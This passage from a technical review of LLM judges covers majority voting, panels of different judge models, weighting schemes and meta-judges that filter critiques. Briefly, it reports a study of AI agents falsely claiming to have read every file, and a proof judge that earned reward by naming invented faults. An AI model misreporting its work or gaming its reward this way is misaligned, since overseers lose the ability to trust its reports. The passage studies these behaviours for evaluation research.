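In the mixed population, μ is 0.70 and ν is 0.5525, so the accuracy of three verdicts must lie between 0.698 and 0.785. The true value, 0.709, is near the bottom of that range. If every item had r = 0.7, ν would be 0.49 and both bounds would equal 0.784, so the two verdicts would determine the accuracy of three exactly.

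Three verdicts are sure to beat one if, when each item is judged twice, items with exactly one right verdict are more than twice as common as items with two wrong ones. The mixed population narrowly fails this test, with 29.5% of items in the first group and 15.25% in the second. A population that fails can still gain from voting, as this one does by 0.9 points, but some other population with the same two-verdict results would lose accuracy.

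With more than three verdicts, M_k(r) contains higher powers of r, and Liu uses a different argument. If a quadratic a + br + cr² is at least as large as M_k(r) for every r between 0 and 1, then its average over the items, a + bμ + cν, is at least as large as the accuracy of the majority. This average can be calculated from the two measured numbers. The lowest such average is the upper bound, and the highest average of a quadratic that never exceeds M_k(r) is the lower bound. Liu proves that no tighter bounds are possible from μ and ν alone.

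The bounds are much looser for very large numbers of verdicts. For the mixed population, the limiting accuracy could be anywhere from 0.405 to 0.995. It depends on whether each item's probability of a correct verdict is above or below one half, and two verdicts cannot distinguish a probability of 0.49 from one of 0.51. The method is more useful for choosing between one, three and five verdicts than for choosing between five and a hundred.

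Liu tested the argument with three small models on two yes-or-no tasks: deciding whether two questions are duplicates, and deciding whether a sentence answers a question. Neither task involves judging solutions, but the argument applies to any verdicts that are either right or wrong. In one experiment, Llama 3.1-8B ran at temperature 2 and gave two verdicts on each of 6,144 pairs of questions. Exactly one verdict was right on 2,310 pairs and both were wrong on 966, so the sample passes the test for a gain. After allowing for sampling error, Liu calculated that using three verdicts would raise accuracy by at least 0.70 points. When Liu collected a third verdict on 1,024 of the pairs, the measured gain was 3.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 4.75.

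Part of such a gain may only recover accuracy that the setup had lost. In another test, Phi-4-mini also ran at temperature 2, and the wording of the question varied at random between calls. Voting over three verdicts raised its accuracy by 4.65 points, to 81.15%, but a single verdict with a fixed, direct prompt was right 84.28% of the time on the same items. Raising Llama's temperature from 0.2 to 2 on the duplicates task lowered the accuracy of a single verdict, while the gain from voting over five verdicts rose from −0.06 to 2.57 points.

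These gains can still change which model is more accurate. On the question-answering task, Phi-4-mini at temperature 2 was 0.86 points behind Llama at temperature 0.2 with one verdict and 1.04 points ahead with five. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest single-verdict accuracy on both tasks, but five verdicts never improved it by more than 0.17 points. At temperature 0.2, its two verdicts on the question-answering task disagreed on only 0.6% of items. Three verdicts cannot change accuracy by more than half the disagreement rate, which limits the change in this case to 0.3 points.

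Forecasting a single value instead of a range requires an assumption about how r varies between items. Liu fitted a standard model of item difficulty to μ and ν. Across 18 combinations of task, judge model and temperature, its forecasts for three and five verdicts were off by about 0.2 points on average and tended to be too high.

All these results assume that the calls are independent once the item is fixed, which would not be true if, for example, one call saw another's output. The sample also has to resemble the items the judge will work on, because μ and ν describe a judge on a particular population.

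### When a majority vote lowers precision

Choosing among candidates requires separate curves for correct and wrong candidates, rather than a single curve for overall accuracy. M_k(q) also gives the probability that a majority of k verdicts is yes when each is yes with probability q. Its average over the correct candidates is the majority's true acceptance rate, T_k, and its average over the wrong candidates is the majority's false acceptance rate, F_k.

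Iyengar uses these two rates to work out when extra verdicts backfire. The analysis, a single-author preprint based on public data, covers a system that picks at random among the candidates that the majority accepts. If a fraction p of a problem's candidates are correct, the share of accepted candidates that are correct is

p T_k / (p T_k + (1 − p) F_k) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p) · (F_k/T_k)).

This is the precision ceiling, the success rate that the system approaches on that problem as the number of candidates grows. For a given p it depends only on the ratio of F_k to T_k. Using k verdicts in place of one therefore lowers the ceiling exactly when

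F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1,

that is, when voting increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true acceptances. A rise in false acceptances is not enough by itself, because true acceptances may rise faster.

Iyengar illustrates both possibilities with a problem where 40% of the candidates are correct. Among the wrong candidates, 60% have an acceptance propensity of 0.75 and the rest have 0.05. A single verdict accepts 47% of the wrong candidates, and a majority of very many verdicts accepts 60%. The effect on the ceiling depends on the correct candidates. In the columns marked "fixed", 90% of them pass every time and 10% never pass. In the columns marked "variable", each passes with probability 0.6. Iyengar gives the values for one verdict and for the limit, and the other values come from the formula for M_k.

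| Verdicts | False acceptance | True acceptance, fixed | Ceiling, fixed | True acceptance, variable | Ceiling, variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.470 | 0.900 | 0.561 | 0.600 | 0.460 |
| 3 | 0.509 | 0.900 | 0.541 | 0.648 | 0.459 |
| 5 | 0.538 | 0.900 | 0.527 | 0.683 | 0.458 |
| 9 | 0.571 | 0.900 | 0.513 | 0.733 | 0.461 |
| Limit | 0.600 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.526 |

When the verdicts on correct candidates are fixed, voting cannot help those candidates, and more wrong ones are accepted with each extra verdict. When those verdicts vary, the ceiling dips slightly and then rises. Testing only three and five verdicts would show no benefit, even though a large number would bring a clear one. The mixed population showed the opposite, a small early gain and then a loss. Results from a few vote counts are therefore weak evidence about the rest of the curve, whether or not they show a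 gain.

The condition applies to problems with many candidates. With few candidates, extra verdicts also change how often the system accepts nothing, and this can matter more than precision.

It also applies to a majority vote followed by a random pick, but the outcome can reverse if the system ranks candidates by their share of yes verdicts. With very many verdicts, that share approaches q. The fixed correct candidates that always pass then score 1 and rank above every wrong candidate, so the system nearly always succeeds if it has enough candidates. The variable correct candidates score 0.6 and rank below the wrong candidates, which score 0.75, so the system nearly always fails. Iyengar proves that, in general, success under best-of-N approaches the precision among candidates with the highest attainable score as the number of candidates grows. Ranking makes better use of repeated verdicts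 than a majority vote does, but only if the candidates the judge passes most often are correct.

### Extra verdicts on mathematics and science questions

Iyengar tested whether real judges meet the condition, using the same pool of eight judges as before. Their verdicts come from the public release of Weaver, a system for combining different judges. Each call goes to one of the eight at random, so a candidate that six judges accept has an acceptance propensity of 0.75. This table compares a single call with the majority of nine calls.

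| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | multiplied by 1.05 | multiplied by 0.75 |
| True acceptance rate | multiplied by 1.03 | multiplied by 1.07 |
| Average precision ceiling | almost unchanged, about 0.72 | from 0.569 to 0.638 |
| Change in problems solved, 4 to 64 candidates | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

On MATH-500, the judges meet the condition for harm. Nine calls raise the false acceptance rate from 0.507 to 0.534 and the true acceptance rate from 0.931 to 0.955. The true acceptance rate was already high and had little room to rise, while many wrong answers convinced most of the judges. The resulting harm is very small. The ceiling falls on 61% of the problems but rises enough on others to leave the average where it was. Nine calls require nine times as much judging as one and bring no benefit.

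The result is the opposite on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Nine calls reduce false acceptances by a quarter. A fall that large means that many of these wrong answers had been accepted by only a minority of the judges, and a majority vote removes such errors. The ceiling rises on 86% of the questions. The share of questions solved rises by 1.2 points with four candidates per question, 3.3 points with 16 and 4.8 points with 64.

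The benefit of adding votes grows with the number of candidates, N, because a larger pool contains more wrong candidates that the judge could accept. When there are only a few candidates, the main obstacle is often that none of them is correct, which more votes cannot fix.

Average acceptance rates would have predicted the size of this gain poorly. Iyengar tried to forecast it from labelled questions, with 32 candidates each, and compared the forecasts with results on other questions.

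| Gain on GPQA from nine calls instead of one | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 1.2 points | 3.3 points | 4.8 points |
| Forecast from rates pooled over all questions | 3.7 points | 7.3 points | 10.0 points |
| Forecast from each question's own candidates and verdicts | 1.2 points | 3.3 points | 4.6 points |

The pooled rates correctly predict the direction of the change in accuracy, but the predicted gain is at least twice the real one. Pooling assumes that the judges are equally reliable on every question, whereas both acceptance rates vary with the question's difficulty. A pilot used to choose the number of verdicts should therefore keep the results for each problem separate.

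These measurements come from a pool of eight judges. Iyengar drew votes from their stored verdicts and ran no new judges, so nine draws must repeat at least one verdict. Voting here averages out disagreement between models, which may be larger or smaller than the variation between runs of one model. A single judge can also have a blind spot that most of the other seven lack, and asking it again would not reveal the error.

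### Repeated verdicts from one judge

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested voting among repeated runs of the same judge. They built 2,458 cases, each with a piece of work by an AI agent, one specific requirement, and a human label for whether the work meets it. The work is either a research report, averaging about 7,000 tokens, or a record of a coding session, averaging about 49,000 tokens and including every action the agent took.

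The voting experiment used a fifth of the cases and six models, including Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.5-27B. Voting improved balanced accuracy modestly for research reports and more for coding sessions, where evidence may be scattered over dozens of steps and a single run can easily miss some of it. Most of the improvement came within the first three to five votes, and accuracy changed little after that.

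Peng and colleagues attribute the levelling-off to the judges' systematic errors. They suggest starting with three to five votes and using more only if tests on the task justify the cost. The shape of their curves fits this explanation, but average accuracy can also stay flat when gains on some items offset losses on others. In the mixed population, accuracy stays between 0.689 and 0.709 as the number of verdicts rises from one to nine, while it rises by five points on the easy items and falls by seven on the hard ones.

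One of their examples shows an error that more runs might not correct. An AI assistant was required not to reveal its hidden instructions. When a user asked for a secret key, the assistant refused, but explained that it had a strict rule against exposing secrets. The judge passed the answer because it checked whether the assistant had revealed the key, not whether it had revealed its instructions. If the judge misreads the requirement this way in most runs, a majority vote will confirm the mistake.

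Changing the prompt can alter such a reading, sometimes with a large effect on the score. Peng and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt that told the judge to require explicit and complete evidence. On coding sessions, it raised the score of Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points and that of GPT-OSS-120B by 8.5, but lowered that of Kimi K2.6 by 9.2. For the two models that improved, the gain was larger than most of the gains from voting described so far, and changing the prompt adds no cost per verdict.

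Voting may remove very little noise when the judge is strong. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Claude Opus 4.8 judged each of 774 incomplete file reviews eight times, deciding whether the agent admitted that its review was incomplete, left this out, or falsely claimed to have read everything. The eight verdicts were unanimous in 91.1% of cases, and a single verdict matched the most common of the eight 97.7% of the time on average. Of the 69 cases without full agreement, 43 were mainly split between the last two options, both of which the researchers count as misleading. They estimated that 80.4% of incomplete reviews were misleading when they used single verdicts, and 81.1% when they repeatedly drew one of the eight verdicts at random for each case.

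For that judge, the most common of eight verdicts would have differed from the original one in only 2.7% of cases, so voting could have changed its accuracy by at most 2.7 points. The repeated runs compare the judge only with itself, so they do not show whether voting would have raised or lowered its accuracy.

Agreement alone can't distinguish a good judge from a bad one. Eight independent verdicts are unanimous 66% of the time if each is right with probability 0.95, and just as often if each is right with probability 0.05, in which case the unanimous verdicts are almost always wrong. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers convinced at least six of the eight judges, so a broad majority in favour is weak evidence there that an answer is correct. Repeated verdicts without labels show how much voting could change the results, but labelled examples are needed to tell whether the change would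 be an improvement.

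## Voting across different judges

A judge that misreads a requirement will probably misread it again on the next run, whereas a different model may read it correctly. This is why a panel has several models vote on the same candidate. If three judges have blind spots that don't overlap, at most one judge is wrong about any candidate, so the majority is always right. If all three share a blind spot, the majority is wrong there, as a single judge would be. Giving one model several prompts can cancel only the mistakes that come from the wording of one prompt.

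Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) made an early case for panels in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. Most evaluations at the time relied on one large judge such as GPT-4, but Verga and colleagues used a panel of smaller models from different families. Across six datasets, the panel outperformed a single large judge, showed less bias towards models from the judges' own families, and cost less than a seventh as much. Outperforming one large judge is easier than outperforming the best judge available, and later studies have compared panels with their own best members.

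### The effective number of votes

Suppose that each of k votes has variance σ², and that the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The variance of the average vote is

(σ²/k) · (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The average of n independent votes has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

If the errors of k judges have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, their votes are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes. This equals k when ρ is 0 and falls to 1 when ρ is 1. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the right answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine votes were worth 9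 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. Five judges gave 1.96. At this correlation, an unlimited number of judges would give only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The formula gives the variance of the average, not the accuracy of a majority vote. In the earlier mixed population of easy and hard items, the correlation between two verdicts is 0.30, so under the formula three votes are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones. But Liu's bounds show that, with the same accuracy and correlation, a majority vote of three can be anywhere from slightly less accurate than a single vote to as accurate as a majority vote of three independent verdicts.

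### Mistakes that different models share

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of Kohli's 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

Choosing judges from different developers helped little. The average correlation was 0.39 between models from different developers and 0.44 between models from the same one. The models in each of the three most correlated pairs were from different developers: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.59), and Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3 (0.56). Changing the wording of the prompt or raising the temperature to 0.5 made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

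The judges' shared errors don't seem to come only from ambiguous items, where an "error" may be a defensible reading that most annotators did not choose. On the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. On RewardBench, where the judges pick the better of two answers, they were equivalent to 1.99.

The same problem appears in other tasks. Kohli cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, which agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks. In mathematics, Iyengar reports wrong answers that convinced at least six of eight judges. For computer programs, Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, found that seven judges from seven companies were worth 2.61 independent votes. The tasks and sets of models differ, but in each case the models' judgments were far from independent.

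### Weighting many weak judges

A plain majority vote counts a judge that is little better than chance as much as a good one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) combined 33 language-model judges and reward models whose individual success rates differed by up to 37.5 percentage points. Learned weights beat a plain average by up to 11.2 points when all the data was labeled, but their accuracy fell by 20.1% on average when only 1% of it was labeled. The paper's system, Weaver, therefore estimates each judge's reliability mainly from how often the judges agree.

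Weaver first turns every score into a yes or no and discards the least informative judges. Let π be the share of candidates that are correct, which Weaver estimates from the labelled 1%, about five to ten questions. Let T_i and F_i be judge i's true and false acceptance rates. If judges err independently once a candidate's correctness is fixed, then

share accepted by judge i = π T_i + (1 − π) F_i

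share accepted by both i and j = π T_i T_j + (1 − π) F_i F_j.

Weaver can count the left-hand sides without labels. With 33 judges, there are 528 pairs and only 66 unknown rates, and Weaver searches for the rates that best fit the counts.

It then scores each candidate by Bayes' rule. The odds that the candidate is correct start at π/(1 − π). A yes from judge i multiplies them by T_i/F_i, and a no multiplies them by (1 − T_i)/(1 − F_i). A yes from the judge in the earlier unanimity example triples the odds, but a yes from a judge with T_i = 60% and F_i = 50% multiplies them by only 1.2.

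The method's weak point is its assumption that the judges are independent. If ten judges all accept the same kind of plausible wrong answer, their agreement looks like reliability, and the method may give them more weight. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also describe grouping questions by their ratio of correct to wrong candidates and fitting each group separately, which seems to need more labels than the 1%.

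Weaver was tested on 100 candidate answers per question, generated by Llama 3.3 70B. The average covers MATH-500, GPQA Diamond (a subset of GPQA) and two sets of MMLU questions.

| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 78.0% | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Self-consistency | 83.0% | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 69.1% |
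| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Coverage | 98.6% | 81.0% | 91.9% |

Weaver closed most of the gap between self-consistency and coverage, and slightly exceeded the 86.7% that OpenAI's o3-mini reasoning model scored with one answer per question. In Iyengar's later analysis of Weaver's published scores, choosing the top-scoring candidate solved 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems, depending on the number of candidates, but only about 43% of GPQA questions, fewer than a single call to a randomly chosen judge (46% to 49%). The GPQA results are not directly comparable, because Iyengar used a larger set of questions and candidates from an older Llama model, but they still give reason to test the weights on each new task.

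Kohli found almost no benefit from weighting. Weights based on each judge's measured accuracy raised the panel's score on the main dataset from 72.0% to 72.2%, and a method that estimates reliability without labels lowered it to 70.7%. Weighting probably helped so little because the nine judges were about equally good, with error rates between 28% and 36%, so equal weights were already close to the best ones. Although weighting can reduce a bad judge's influence, it cannot correct a mistake that every judge makes.

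Running 33 judges on every candidate takes a lot of compute, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model with about 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's combined score. It kept 98.2% of Weaver's performance when they trained it on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. They put the compute per question at 35.35 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations) for the full set of judges and 1.01 for the small model, a reduction of about 97%. Their headline reduction of 99.97% probably refers to judging alone, since they also report that the small model adds only 0.57% to the compute used to generate the candidates. As a discriminative verifier, the small model needs only one run per candidate.

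### Whether to drop the weakest judges

A judge that is usually wrong can still be informative. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) considers judges that choose between two answers, err independently and are each right with a known probability p. The best way to combine their votes is to weight each one by log(p / (1 − p)). The weight is 0.85 for a judge that is right 70% of the time, zero for one that is right half the time, and −0.85 for one that is right 30% of the time. The negative weight reverses the vote, so the 30% judge is exactly as useful as the 70% judge. More generally, adding a judge cannot worsen an ideal predictor built with full knowledge of how every judge behaves, because the predictor can always ignore the new vote.

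A real system has to learn the weights from labelled examples. Li compared full panels of 38 to 174 judges with small panels of the most accurate ones on four sets of paired answers. Without further adjustment, the small panels did better. On JudgeBench, the best three judges were right 80.3% of the time, against 73.9% for all 38. Li then calibrated the combined scores by fitting a curve that turns each score into a probability matching the labels. After calibration, the full panel gave better probabilities than the best five judges on all four sets.

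These results call for caution. In one of Li's tests, calibration raised the accuracy of a plain majority vote on JudgeBench from 70.4% to 100%. Calibration only rescales the share of yes votes, so it cannot separate two items with the same share. The jump to 100% suggests that nearly every item had the same label and that the calibration curve had learned to predict it. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about whether weak judges help. The theoretical argument still holds, but it requires enough labels to estimate how each judge errs.

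### Votes that can change the result

Replacing one vote on a panel of seven judges can flip a 4–3 majority but not a 5–2 majority. Adding two judges to the seven can also overturn only a 4–3 majority, because two new votes can overcome a lead of one but not a lead of three. The value of another vote therefore depends on how accurate it is when the panel is nearly tied.

Shu had seven models judge 3,241 programs, written by seven other models, without running them. Shu then replaced one randomly chosen judge's vote with the result of running about a fifth of the program's tests. The panel's accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.3%, and the whole gain came from the 16.2% of programs with a 4–3 split, where accuracy rose by 11.2 points. The effective number of votes, which is meant to reflect how independent the votes are, barely changed, from 2.61 to 2.57. Judged by that measure alone, the replacement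 would have seemed not worth making.

On those programs, the panel was right 62.1% of the time and the partial tests 81.7%, a difference of 19.6 points. When the tests disagree with a 4–3 majority, they overturn it only if they replace one of the four majority votes. This happens four times in seven, so the gain is 4/7 of 19.6, or 11.2 points. Always replacing a majority vote gains the full 19.6 points and raised overall accuracy to 85.6%.

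One of the programs counts the n-digit numbers that start or end with 1. For n above 1, it correctly returns 18 × 10^(n−2). Four of the seven judges rejected it, one of them after deriving a wrong formula. The program passed the partial tests, which reversed the rejection.

Unlike another judge, the partial set of tests could never reject a correct program, because Shu defined a correct program as one that passes the full set. The near-ties also contained only 199 of the panel's 569 errors. In the other 370, the wrong side led by at least three votes, so replacing one judge could not have corrected the verdict.

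### A panel or the best judge

In the studies by Kohli and Shu, a majority vote was rarely better than the panel's best member. The first three rows of this table cover Kohli's sentence tasks, which have the same kind of human labels.

| Task | Judges | Effective votes | Majority accuracy | Best judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 9 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 9 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
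| AlphaNLI | 9 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 9 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Computer programs (Shu) | 7 | 2.61 | 82.4% | 87.2% |

Weaker judges can outvote a better one even if their errors are independent. Suppose that the best of three judges is right with probability a and the other two with probability b. The other two change the outcome only when both disagree with the best judge. They improve the majority if they are more likely to correct it than to overrule it wrongly:

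(1 − a) b² > a (1 − b)².

Suppose three judges vote and their errors are independent. If the best judge is right 90% of the time and the other two are equally accurate, the majority beats the best judge only when the other two are each right more than 75% of the time. At 80% each, the majority is right 92.8% of the time. At 60% each, it is right only 79.2% of the time, which is worse than using the best judge alone. If the judges share errors, the other two usually need to be even more accurate for voting to help.

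The last column, however, depends on labels, which are needed to identify the best judge. Without them, a user who picks one judge may pick a poor one. In Shu's panel, individual accuracy ranged from 58.5% to 87.2%, so the majority vote was much safer than picking a judge at random. A panel also dilutes any one judge's bias toward answers from its own model family, a benefit Verga and colleagues reported.

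Repeating the best judge avoids votes from weaker judges but usually adds little independent information. If a judge is right 70% of the time and two of its runs disagree on 10% of items, the correlation between their errors is 1 − 0.10 / (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.76. Any number of runs is then equivalent to at most 1.3 independent votes. Verdicts may vary little even on near-ties. Shu made five calls at temperature 0 for each of 15 pairings of a judge with a closely contested program, and the verdict changed in only three pairings.

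Saad-Falcon and colleagues made the most direct comparison between adding different judges and sampling the same judge repeatedly. Adding judges one at a time, best first, improved results by up to 8.5% over the best judge alone, though the gains shrank as the panel grew. Collecting several scores from each judge, by varying the prompt or temperature, improved results only modestly. These results favour using different judges when many are available and a system can weight them well. However, the study ranked the judges using the correct answers, which makes a panel look better than one assembled without labels.

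A panel is therefore the better choice when its members are about equally accurate and make different mistakes, or when there are enough labelled examples to weight their votes. A single judge is better when labelled examples show that it is clearly more accurate than the others. Running that judge repeatedly is worthwhile only if its verdicts vary between runs and the wrong ones are usually in the minority. Neither Kohli nor Shu tested a vote over repeated runs of the best judge, so whether nine runs of that judge would beat one run of each of nine models is still an open question.

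## Checking the critiques before counting them

A vote counts verdicts without using the reasons given for them. If one critique of Carol's 12% points out the unconverted minutes and another misses them, the vote is tied, although anyone who reads both can see which verdict is right. Voting also discards useful information when the candidate is correct. If the judge rejects the 20% because of an error that isn't there, that verdict cancels out a sound one.

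A meta-judge is a model that assesses critiques or verdicts and decides which of them count. Suppose that the judge's verdict on some candidate is right with probability r, and that the meta-judge keeps a right verdict with probability s and a wrong one with probability w. The share of right verdicts among those it keeps is

r s / (r s + (1 − r) w),

so the filter multiplies the odds of a right verdict by s/w. On the hard items in the earlier mixed population, r was 0.45, and extra votes made the majority more likely to be wrong. If a meta-judge keeps 80% of the right verdicts and 50% of the wrong ones, 57% of the remaining verdicts are right, and extra votes begin to help. The filter has to be good, though: at r = 0.2, s must be more than four times w.

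The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) describes selecting reliable judgments from among several as underexplored. Existing systems differ mainly in what the meta-judge looks for.

### Choosing one critique out of 28

An early system kept one critique and discarded the rest. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, to find bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs and rated critiques of the programs, and a reward model learned to predict the ratings.

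To get a better critique of a new program, the system makes CriticGPT quote a passage of the code and comment on it. It samples four such openings, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and samples four continuations of each, every one with a further quoted passage. After four rounds there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques. The system picks the one with the highest value of

reward score + c × number of quoted passages,

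where c is a setting. Suppose one critique scores 2.0 and quotes two passages, and another scores 1.2 and quotes five. At c = 0.1 the totals are 2.2 and 1.7, so the short critique wins. At c = 0.5 they are 3.0 and 3.7, and the long one wins.

Raising c catches more real bugs, but it also lets in more invented bugs and trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues found the same trade-off between models, with those that invented bugs more often also catching more real ones. They did not know which balance would be best for the people who use the critiques.

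Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique caught about as many bugs as the model and reported fewer invented ones, a better balance than the model could reach alone. They often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own, so much of their contribution was checking complaints one at a time. They could also run the code, which the model could not.

### Keeping the better half of the votes

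Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, used a trained model to check the critiques, and kept several critiques instead of one. Their judge, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, is a fine-tuned Gemma model with 27 billion parameters. It judges answers to all kinds of questions, including many with no fixed standard of quality, so it begins each run by writing its own principles, the criteria a good answer to that question should meet. It then critiques the answers against those principles and gives each one a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

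Liu and colleagues first trained the judge on a larger model's judgments, after removing those that disagreed with the known best answer. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when the judge gave the best answer the highest score and −1 otherwise. Training without the principles lowered accuracy from 69.9% to 67.5%, measured with a single run at temperature 0.

For k verdicts, the system shuffles the order of the answers before each run and adds up the scores that each answer receives. A sum keeps more detail than a vote, but one bad critique can dominate it, as in this invented example:

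| Run | Score of answer A | Score of answer B | Meta-judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Sum of all four | 25 | 27 | |
| Sum of runs 1 and 2 | 15 | 12 | |

Three of the four runs score A higher, but run 3 gives B the higher total. The meta-judge, which Liu and colleagues call a meta reward model, rates each run's principles and critique. The system then adds up the scores from only the better-rated half of the runs, so A wins.

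The meta reward model is a discriminative model, also built on Gemma with 27 billion parameters. It is trained on judgments, some of them written by DeepSeek-GRM itself, each labeled by whether it gave the best answer the highest score. It therefore learns to predict whether a verdict is right. A judgment full of invented faults is still labeled correct if it gives the best answer the highest score.

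Liu and colleagues measured how often the judge picked the best answer on four benchmarks. One PPE set covers human preferences, the other covers questions with checkable answers, and RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Benchmark | One run | Plain sum, k = 8 | Guided, k = 8 | Plain sum, k = 32 | Guided, k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 85.2% | 87.7% | 89.8% | 88.5% | 90.4% |
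| PPE preference | 62.4% | 64.9% | 66.4% | 65.3% | 67.2% |
| PPE correctness | 59.5% | 60.3% | 63.0% | 60.4% | 63.2% |
| RMB | 64.4% | 69.5% | 68.8% | 69.7% | 70.3% |
| Average | 67.9% | 70.6% | 72.0% | 71.0% | 72.8% |

Guided voting with eight runs counts only four verdicts, yet on average it beats the plain sum of 32 verdicts. The meta reward model writes no text, so it adds little compute to a run.

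Most of the gain from plain voting only makes up for what was lost by sampling at temperature 0.5, the setting used for the runs in the table. A single run at temperature 0 averaged 69.9%. Compared with that, summing eight runs adds 0.7 points and summing 32 adds 1.1, while guided voting over the same numbers of runs adds 2.1 and 2.9.

Guidance barely helped with mathematics. On pairs of solutions to MATH problems, accuracy with 32 runs was 69.4% with a plain sum and 70.0% with guidance. PPE correctness has five parts, and about two thirds of the improvement from guidance came from the one that tests whether answers follow precise instructions, where accuracy rose from 61.0% to 70.4%. On programs, the judge was right 50.8% of the time even with guidance, barely better than guessing between two answers. When Liu and colleagues showed the judge the correct answer, its accuracy on PPE correctness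 rose to 91.6%. The problem was mostly that the judge didn't know the right answer, and neither taking more votes nor choosing them better fixed that.

The number of verdicts to keep also depends on the task. On PPE correctness, keeping only the verdict that the meta reward model rated highest out of 32 gave 65.2%, compared with 64.7% for keeping eight, 63.2% for 16 and 60.4% for all 32. On RMB, keeping only the top-rated verdict gave the worst result, 65.2%, compared with 69.7% for keeping all 32. An ordinary discriminative model that Liu and colleagues trained for comparison had the same strengths and weaknesses, with 66.7% on PPE correctness and 57.9% on RMB. The meta reward model may therefore be partly judging the answers itself, with its own preferences counting for more as it discards more critiques.

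Liu and colleagues also compared extra runs with larger models. On RewardBench, versions of the judge with 236 and 671 billion parameters scored 85.3% and 88.4% with one run each. The 27-billion-parameter judge matched the largest with a plain sum of 32 runs (88.5%) and beat it with eight guided runs (89.8%). But the two larger versions were trained without reinforcement learning and on fewer filtered examples. A 27-billion-parameter version that also skipped reinforcement learning scored 85.3% with eight runs, the same as the 236-billion-parameter version and 3.1 points below the largest. Eight runs therefore did not fully make up for the difference in size once the training was more alike.

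### Testing whether a named fault is real

A judge rewarded only for correct verdicts can learn to give bad reasons for them. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* when they trained a model to judge mathematical proofs. The judge lists the faults in a proof and gives a mark of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions and 0 for one with a fatal error. In the first stage of training, its reward was 1 minus the distance between its mark and an expert's. It could therefore earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right mark, even if the fault it named was not there.

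Shao and colleagues therefore asked mathematicians to rate the judge's analyses, and trained a meta-verifier to predict the ratings. Given the problem, the proof and the analysis, the meta-verifier first checks that the proof contains the passages described in the analysis. It then checks whether each alleged fault is real and whether the mark follows from the faults. An analysis gets 0 if all the alleged faults are invented, 0.5 if some are, and 1 if all are real and the wording and the mark are also right.

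The judge's new reward was the old one multiplied by this rating, so a correct mark supported only by invented faults received no reward. The average rating of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the marks became no more accurate. The meta-verifier that produced these ratings had also been used to train the judge, so they may overstate the improvement. The training improved the judge's reasons for its marks, which matter when a generator uses them to revise a proof.

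The meta-verifier looks only for false alarms. Its instructions tell it to approve an analysis that finds no faults, even if the proof contains obvious errors. Shao and colleagues rely on repeated sampling to catch what a single analysis misses, and they combined the two ideas to label new proofs for training without human help:

1. The judge writes k independent analyses of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a fault m times, and the analysis is valid if a majority of the checks confirm it.
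3. If at least t valid analyses give the lowest mark that the proof received, that mark becomes its label. If no check of any analysis turns up a real fault, the label is 1. Any other proof goes to a human expert or out of the data.

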